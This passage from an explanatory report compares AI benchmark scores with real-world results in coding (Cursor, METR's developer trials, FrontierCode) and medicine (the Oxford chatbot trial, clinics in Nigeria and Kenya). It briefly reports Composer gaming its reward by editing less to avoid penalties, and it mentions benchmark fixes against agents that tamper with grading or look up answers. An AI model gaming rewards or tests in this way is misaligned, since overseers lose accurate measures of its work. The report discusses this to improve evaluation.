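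Cursor's own offline tests do not always predict results with users either. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain tested a tool that finds code by meaning instead of exact wording. It raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% on a benchmark of questions about codebases. In an A/B test where both groups used the same model, it raised code retention by only 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files.

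Both results favour the tool, but a company deciding whether the tool was worth its cost could draw opposite conclusions from them. Heule and colleagues point out that the A/B test covered all requests, many of which need no search. If the tool raised retention by 6 points in the 5% of requests that needed it and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points. The measures also differ, since a better answer about the code does not always lead to code that people keep.

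Cursor also ran a live test of a more expensive model for summarising long conversations. Heule and Katz report that it made a negligible difference to the quality of the agent's work, so the company shelved the idea.

Live measures also have faults. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Keep Rate could similarly be high because an agent attempted only easy edits, or because users left code in place without reading it. Cursor therefore also runs each new version of Composer through CursorBench before release, to catch problems that the live data might hide.

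### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro from its index for coding agents. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three equally weighted benchmarks in the November version: Terminal-Bench 4.1; SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which has 124 questions about how existing code works; and FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which has 132 changes to open-source projects.

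Benchmark builders are still correcting both kinds of error in their tests. Terminal-Bench 4.1 keeps the tasks from version 4.0 but fixes checks that rejected valid solutions and makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grading. The benchmark also uses an AI judge, which reads the log of every passing attempt and scores the attempt zero if the agent looked up the answer.

FrontierCode comes closest to METR's question of whether a maintainer would accept the change. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, developed it with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers wrote both the checks a change must pass, called "blockers", and the criteria that only affect how high a passing change scores.

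One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The program's output was the same as the intended solution's. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, so the model's solution failed a blocker and scored zero.

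Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Meta's Muse Wonder 24.3%. On the previous version, Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and Muse Wonder 47.0%. Because the tasks and criteria changed together, these scores do not show which change widened Opus 5.5's lead over Muse Wonder from 7.6 points to 21.2.

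Written criteria make the grading more consistent than it was among METR's maintainers, who rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. But the criteria reflect one maintainer's judgement, and other maintainers of the FrontierCode projects would probably choose some of the blockers differently.

Some benchmarks are private. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) lists scores from 16.0 to 60.4 for 58 combinations of model and settings on CursorBench 4.0 as of mid-November. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so replacing two or three of them could change the ranking.

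Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) advises companies to narrow the choice with public benchmarks and then compare the remaining models on the company's own work, starting with five to ten common tasks. A trial that small will reveal only large differences. If two models succeed on 60% and 80% of such work, the gap on ten tasks is about one standard error. A company whose developers judge the results could also copy METR's control by including some changes it accepted in the past, to find out how often they reject good work.

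## Coding assistants: what trials with working developers found

A coding agent can pass a benchmark's tests, and even satisfy a maintainer, but still slow its user down. To measure this directly, METR, which also ran the maintainer study, timed developers on their own work with and without AI in early 2025. Developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR's second trial, with newer tools, suggested that AI saved time, but METR did not trust the result because so many developers by then disliked working without AI.

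### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real issues from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they didn't expect it to help.

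The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, which matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer with an AI tool may write longer code for the same function, or split one change into three, and so appear more productive without getting more done. Time spent on a task defined in advance is harder to inflate. METR calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI barred) − 1

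The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it barred, taking about two hours each. On raw averages, issues took 34% longer with AI. The forecasts made before the coin flip suggested that the issues with AI allowed were, by chance, slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. This interval only just excludes no effect, but it comfortably excludes the 20% saving that the developers believed in.

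Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time. The tools they tested are also now well out of date.

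### A survey and a stopwatch would have disagreed

The table converts everybody's estimate into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

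A company that ran this trial as its pilot and asked the developers at the end whether AI had helped would conclude that the tools save a fifth of their time and buy licences for everyone, but it would cancel the project if it compared the recorded times instead.

The developers' mistake was easy to make because nobody did the same issue twice, so they had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved 20% must think it would otherwise have taken 149 minutes, when the true figure is 100. The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, as their forecasts for individual issues had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

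Some of the developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which can easily feel like taking less time. A satisfaction survey would have picked up the reduced effort, and an employer who worries about tired staff has good reason to care about it. But saving effort is different from saving time, much as a thumbs-up for GPT-4o was different from good advice.

The task times in METR's trial were also self-reported, since the developers logged their own minutes. But writing down how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions, and METR had recordings of many tasks to compare with the logs.

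Surveys from 2026 show large gains, but these are also self-reported. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard that takes minutes but matters little to the project. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown in different people during the same period. METR's staff, who knew about that slowdown, reported the smallest gains of any group.

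### The second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results on February 24 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

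| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups, and their average, weighted by precision, is about 6% less time.

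The evidence that AI's effect changed between the trials is stronger than the evidence that it saved time in the later one. In the first trial, the 16 developers took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the later trial, the ten who returned took 0.82 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The comparison is rough because those ten may not be typical of the original 16.

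### Which way each bias pushes

METR considers its new estimates a poor guide to the real effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Random assignment makes the two sets of tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for people and tasks that never enter the trial.

More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. If those who refused are the ones who gain most from it, the measured time saving is too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably lowered the measured saving too, since developers who like using AI were offered less to work without it. Lower pay could also have changed the mix of participants in other ways, with an unknown effect.

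Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how this changes the result. A developer has seven ordinary tasks, which take 60 minutes each by hand and 57 with AI. Three other tasks suit AI unusually well and take 120 minutes by hand but 30 with AI.

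| Tasks submitted (invented) | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 780 | 489 | 37% |
| Seven ordinary, one suited to AI | 540 | 429 | 21% |
| Seven ordinary | 420 | 399 | 5% |

The true saving on the developer's work is 37%, but a trial of the seven ordinary tasks would find 5%. Recruiting a hundred developers who behave the same way would only narrow the interval around 5%.

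Some participants also did not finish tasks for which METR had prohibited AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the average time without AI was too low, and the measured time saving was again too small.

Running several agents at once can make the measured time saving too low or too high, depending on which minutes the developer logs. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, does unrelated work for 30 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Logging all 50 minutes gives a saving of 17%, which is too low because the developer also did other work in that time. Logging only the 20 minutes spent on the task gives 67%, which is too high if switching between tasks slowed down the other work.

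METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. That argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since developers were wrong even about the direction of the average effect. If their guesses about individual tasks were no better than chance, holding tasks back would not bias the result. But developers are unlikely to imagine a difference as large as two hours versus 20, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias. Its size is much less certain. If the missing tasks made up a third of the work and AI halved the time they took, the new developers' estimated speedup would rise from 4% to about 19%.

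### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, avoids these problems by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

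Participants in this design never have to work without AI, and they can't withhold tasks. But METR learns only how much one model improves on another, not how much either improves on working by hand. A result from one optimisation task, where success can be measured by timing the script, is also weak evidence of how useful the models are for maintaining a large codebase written by other people.

### Faster coding and finished work

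A larger study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but there was no statistically significant rise in finished work, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The firms were not assigned at random, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

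An NBER study of 100,000 developers also found that the gains shrank between writing code and releasing software. Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. A pilot manager could truthfully report any of these figures as the productivity gain.

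Researchers disagree about how much the rest of the work limits the gain. In the NBER study, economists at MIT and Wharton estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and a value near zero means hardly at all. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues for a higher value at Anthropic, though some METR colleagues disagree. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in earlier years. With an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would imply that they now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. If the elasticity is 1 and coding used to take half their time, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

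That estimate depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess from that trial is 1.83. If Anthropic's code is that much longer for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to a factor of 4.4 and the gain in output to about 2.1. The two estimates of elasticity may also both be roughly right, because a researcher who codes an extra experiment can use the result immediately, whereas a new app has to be reviewed, released and find users.

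Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 7, 2026) reports a similar outcome from a randomised trial outside software development. The company randomly chose 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave them free access to Claude Code for two months. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so this may change. Access also changed what people did only moderately, with 34% using AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group.

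Anthropic also followed researchers who had chosen to use coding agents, and these researchers produced more research than those who had not. A university that compared its keen users with everyone else could wrongly credit the tool for such a difference, because more productive people may have adopted it first.

Measures of time and output also leave out what developers learn. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers. AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who used it to get explanations instead of delegating the work. A firm that wants its junior staff to be able to check an agent's code in two years might count lower comprehension against a tool, even if the tool saves them time now.

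### METR's time horizons in November 2026

METR's benchmark results have meanwhile risen steeply. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it is dependable on tasks that take a person ten hours. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

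METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates these measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. On the earlier chart, the time horizon had doubled every four months. The models did less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

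The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would turn a horizon of ten hours into about four hours or 23. A tenfold rise in the horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

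The tasks may also differ from a developer's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and notes that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' figures. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, but an error that large would be surprising.

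### What the benchmark and the trials jointly support

During METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent working alone could often write the core of such a change but left out documentation, tests or other requirements, so it is not very surprising that developers lost time on prompting and corrections. Results on METR's benchmark have since improved rapidly, and the second trial's results moved in the expected direction. That trial's main biases probably make the time saving look smaller than it was. Together, the benchmark and trial results make it likely that coding tools save experienced developers time in late 2026, at least on well-defined tasks with automatic checks, and the 19% slowdown in the first trial is no longer a good reason to reject them.

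But a company cannot turn a longer horizon into a number of hours saved. Suppose a developer spends half the week writing code and half on reviews, meetings and deciding what to build. If AI makes the coding k times as fast, the same work takes

0.5 + 0.5/k

of a week. With k = 2 that is 75% of a week, with k = 4 about 63%, and with k = 8 about 56%. Each doubling saves less than the one before, and the total never falls below half. If the extra code adds a tenth of a week of reviewing, as it might in firms like those Chen and Stratton studied, the figure for k = 8 goes back up to 66%, and an agent that is four times as fast without the extra reviewing would be the better buy.

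A company could measure this in its own pilot by randomly assigning whole teams to an old or a new AI tool, so that nobody has to give up AI, and comparing how many features they ship and how much time they spend on reviews. Before assigning the teams, it should ask developers to list all their planned work and mark any tasks they would rather leave out of the pilot. The more tasks they mark, the less the company should trust the result.

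## Medical advice: models that identify the condition and users who do not

METR's trials measured what programmers achieved with an AI tool rather than what the tool could do alone. The gap between the two can be much wider in medicine. In a trial led from the University of Oxford, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given a full description of the patient. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same patients named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who had no model.

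### Ten scenarios, three models and a control group

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. Bean had also led the review of 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about falling ill in everyday life and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, bleeding around the brain gives a student a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Four other doctors read the scenarios without seeing those answers and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

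The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Command R+, from Cohere, searches the internet before it answers. The control group used what they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they based that choice on. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

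| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Right course of action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the participants with a model named one, about 47% of the control group did.

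The drop from 95% to 34% applies only to identifying the condition. On the course of action, which matters more for a patient's safety, the models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, so accuracy had less room to fall. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The scoring rule may also have widened the gap in identifying conditions. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were right. If each condition on a list has a 39% chance of being right, independently of the others, a list of one includes a right answer 39% of the time and a list of five does so 92% of the time. A model that gives long lists when tested alone therefore scores higher, even if each condition it names is no more likely to be right.

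Afterwards, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions. A pilot that relied on such a survey would have favoured GPT-4o, although its users had done no better than the control group on one question and worse on the other.

### Where the right answer was lost

Much of the loss happened before the models replied. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned the location, severity or frequency of the pain.

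A doctor would ask about relevant details that a patient leaves out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients first say and a usable description of their case the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Patients can evidently supply most of the information needed for a diagnosis, but they may not know which details matter until someone asks.

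The models also made mistakes. One gave an incomplete American phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency line. In the most serious example, two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in similar words, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign, so missing information probably explains part of the difference. The other answer was still wrong, because that person had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together are alarming even without a sudden onset.

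Participants also left at least half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one.

Participants had little to help them choose among the conditions the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants' own lists were 38.7% correct, slightly more than the 34.0% expected from picking at random. A model that named only one condition would leave users less to choose from, but it would also mislead them more strongly when it was wrong.

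### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer would normally check a medical model with exam questions. Bean and colleagues used 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios. MedQA is a benchmark based on American medical licensing exams. Across three models, ten scenarios and two measures of success, the models' exam scores were higher than their users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

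The exam scores hardly correlated with the users' results, so they did not show which conditions users would struggle with, and a developer could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Some of the weak correlation is noise, because the sets of questions were small. The tinnitus set had six questions, and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers increasingly consider such benchmarks insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for clinical use.

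Simulated patients are meant to make testing more realistic. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and then answer the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both much more often than the human participants did.

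The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. Ten of them tried each combination of model and scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. In scenarios where the simulated patients chose correctly 10 percentage points more often, people did so only two or three points more often. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to people's. The simulation used one prompt and one model from 2024, so a better one may be possible, but its builders would need results from real people to check it.

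### Splitting the loss into three steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and real use contributed to the drop from 95% to 34%. They write the gap as a sum,

result in use − benchmark score = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃

where each Γ is the change in the score when one of the benchmark's assumptions gives way to what really happens.

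| Test | Relevant condition named | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | – |
| Participants' own wording, one message | 83% | −12 |
| Real conversation with a participant | 64% | −19 |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | −30 |

The first two changes total 31 points, which Raman and colleagues attribute to "task assumptions" about the messages between user and model. The remaining 30 points come from an "outcome assumption" that the user's decision will match the model's answer.

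The size of each drop depends on the order of the two changes. In the table, switching to participants' wording comes first and preserves 87% of the correct answers (83/95), and switching to a real conversation then preserves 77% of the remainder (64/83). If the order were reversed and those proportions stayed the same, the conversation would lower the score by 22 points (95 to 73) and the wording by only 9 (73 to 64). The total drop would still be 31 points, but the conversation would account for more of it.

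The proportions may also change. In a conversation, a model can ask about a symptom that the user forgot to mention. This helps when the first message is incomplete but not when a doctor has already written everything down, so the effect of conversation depends on how the first message is worded.

Raman and colleagues point out that the combined task share does not change when the two task steps swap places. It does change if the user's decision comes earlier. In their figures, users keep 53% of the correct answers (34/64). Suppose users first read the model's answers to the doctors' full descriptions and kept the same 53%. The score would fall 45 points, from 95% to 50%, and incomplete wording and conversation would then account for only 16 points. The finding that task and outcome assumptions each explain about half of the gap is therefore partly a result of the order. Researchers could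 test the alternative order by showing participants those answers and recording what they conclude.

The 64% is also slightly lower than the 66 to 73% that Bean and colleagues counted in the conversations, presumably because the scoring differed. With their average of 69%, the task share would be 26 points and the users' share about 35 points.

### Why a better benchmark cannot close the last step

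Benchmark builders can make a chatbot benchmark's messages and replies more realistic by collecting patients' own messages and whole conversations. They can then check statistically whether the test conversations resemble the real ones. This would deal with the first two steps.

Users decide whether to follow a model's medical advice after the conversation ends. Two groups of patients could have word-for-word identical conversations with a model, after which the first group trusts the advice and goes to hospital while the second distrusts chatbots and stays at home. Any method of scoring the conversations would give both groups the same score, so the developer has to find out what the patients did.

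Better models could still reduce the loss. A reply that puts the most likely condition first and explains why it is urgent might persuade more people than one that mentions it partway through a list, but the developer would need to test both replies on people to know. An organisation can also change the setting, for instance by having a nurse follow up on urgent recommendations, so that the final decision depends less on the patient.

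Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark builders publish a short form, the BenchmarkCard, stating what their test assumes. It records who wrote the examples, whether each contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its output counts as the final decision, and what the score measures. A hospital then marks which assumptions hold for its own patients. The card for the Oxford scenarios records that doctors wrote the examples, each example was complete, the model answered a single message, and its answer counted as the decision, but hardly any of this holds for a patient typing at home.

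The hospital would then collect some real conversations, measure how far the score drops, and run a trial only for the assumptions that conversations cannot test. This is cheaper than a trial of every model, but Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards improve decisions. A card can show that an assumption fails without showing whether the failure lowers the score by two points or thirty.

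They also contrast medicine with programming, where they consider tests representative of real use. One reason to doubt this is that METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed such tests. Code can run in a closed test environment, but that environment also excludes the people who review and maintain the code.

### Newer models and real patients

The three models in the Oxford trial are well out of date, and newer ones do better when tested without users. In a comparison by NYU Langone Health, reported in heise online's *Medicine*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised tools for doctors in all three areas tested.

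More medical knowledge would have helped little in the Oxford trial. If the models had named a relevant condition in 100% of cases instead of 95%, and the same proportion of correct answers had been lost at later steps, users' success rate would have risen from 34% to about 36%. Newer models could help more by asking better questions and giving clearer advice. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results for users.

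Realistic wording can also raise a score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of the emergency cases tested. The product was unavailable in the researchers' region, so they tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios. The models scored 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages written as a patient would write them. An exam format can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as missing answer lines did in RSI Arena. But researchers wrote these messages, so they may be more complete than those of the Oxford participants, and nobody had to act on the replies.

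The Oxford participants were also paid £2.25 each to imagine having symptoms they had just read about. Real patients have a stronger reason to get the answer right, and they can press on the sore place and answer questions that the scenario does not cover. But they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to tell which way using imagined symptoms biased the results.

Google's AMIE, a system built to take medical histories, has had a small trial with real patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. It gave them a list of possible diagnoses, and their doctors received the transcript. AMIE's suggestions matched the diagnosis later confirmed in more than half of cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic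 AI* (2026) reports that its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it could not see the patients' records. Patients and clinicians both responded well.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group.

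The AMIE trial avoided both main losses in the Oxford trial. The system asked the questions, so patients did not have to know what to report, and a doctor made the decisions. Its good results therefore do not contradict the Oxford trial, but suggest that a model may be more useful for preparing for a visit to the doctor than for replacing one.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) also summarises a favourable result for patients deciding on their own. The study, by Cotte and colleagues, compared what patients using an AI symptom checker intended to do with the care they actually sought, and found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of healthcare. This may be partly because symptom checkers usually lead people through a series of questions. Such evidence of behaviour is unusual. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for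 health purposes*, a review of the research, found that studies of trust in chatbots' advice mostly recorded what people said they would do.

### Health workers in Nigeria

Clinicians do not always benefit from a model's advice, even though their training should make them better than the public at judging it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. Another study found that doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and they also did worse than the model alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose overall, but they also adopted some of the model's wrong answers.

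*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of judging the same advice. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. After each consultation, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

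| Who or what judged the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Health workers | It helped provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors reading the notes of 59 patients | Plans with an error fell by 15.8 points, from 63.4% |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Fell by 3.6 points, from 93.2% (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, whole blinded sample | Fell by 0.9 points, from 64.2% (not significant) |
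| Laboratory tests | No significant rise in detected cases |

In response to the advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. On-site physicians found a few clear improvements. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points and the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points. But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

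The academic doctors and the on-site physicians disagreed most about patients with high blood pressure. The model often recommended more treatment for it, and the academic doctors expected larger benefits from this than the on-site physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about long-term risks. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have thought that the treatment would not work or would not help with the problem that had brought the patients in. Chance may also have contributed to the disagreement, since the two estimates for the 59 patients would differ by about 1.9 standard errors if they were independent.

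Laboratory results provide a check on the model's advice that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The advice removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money, and one that would have been positive. The health worker was responsible for that missed positive, having deleted the test after the model advised making sure it was positive. The advice also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive.

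The model recommended an average of 3.76 changes per patient. According to a later analysis with GPT-5, 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Having a person check the advice therefore protected patients less than one might expect, because it raised the share of recommendations that brought the plan closer by only five percentage points. The Oxford participants made a similarly small improvement, from 34.0% to 38.7%.

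Incomplete notes were a smaller part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's record of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Some of those recommendations may have been sensible, because a physician's plan is a good but imperfect approximation of the right treatment.

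### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest trials took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda used OpenAI's models to build a tool called AI Consult. It reads the notes as the officer types them and comments when it finds a possible mistake, with red alerts for the most serious ones. The officer doesn't have to ask it anything and can ignore its comments.

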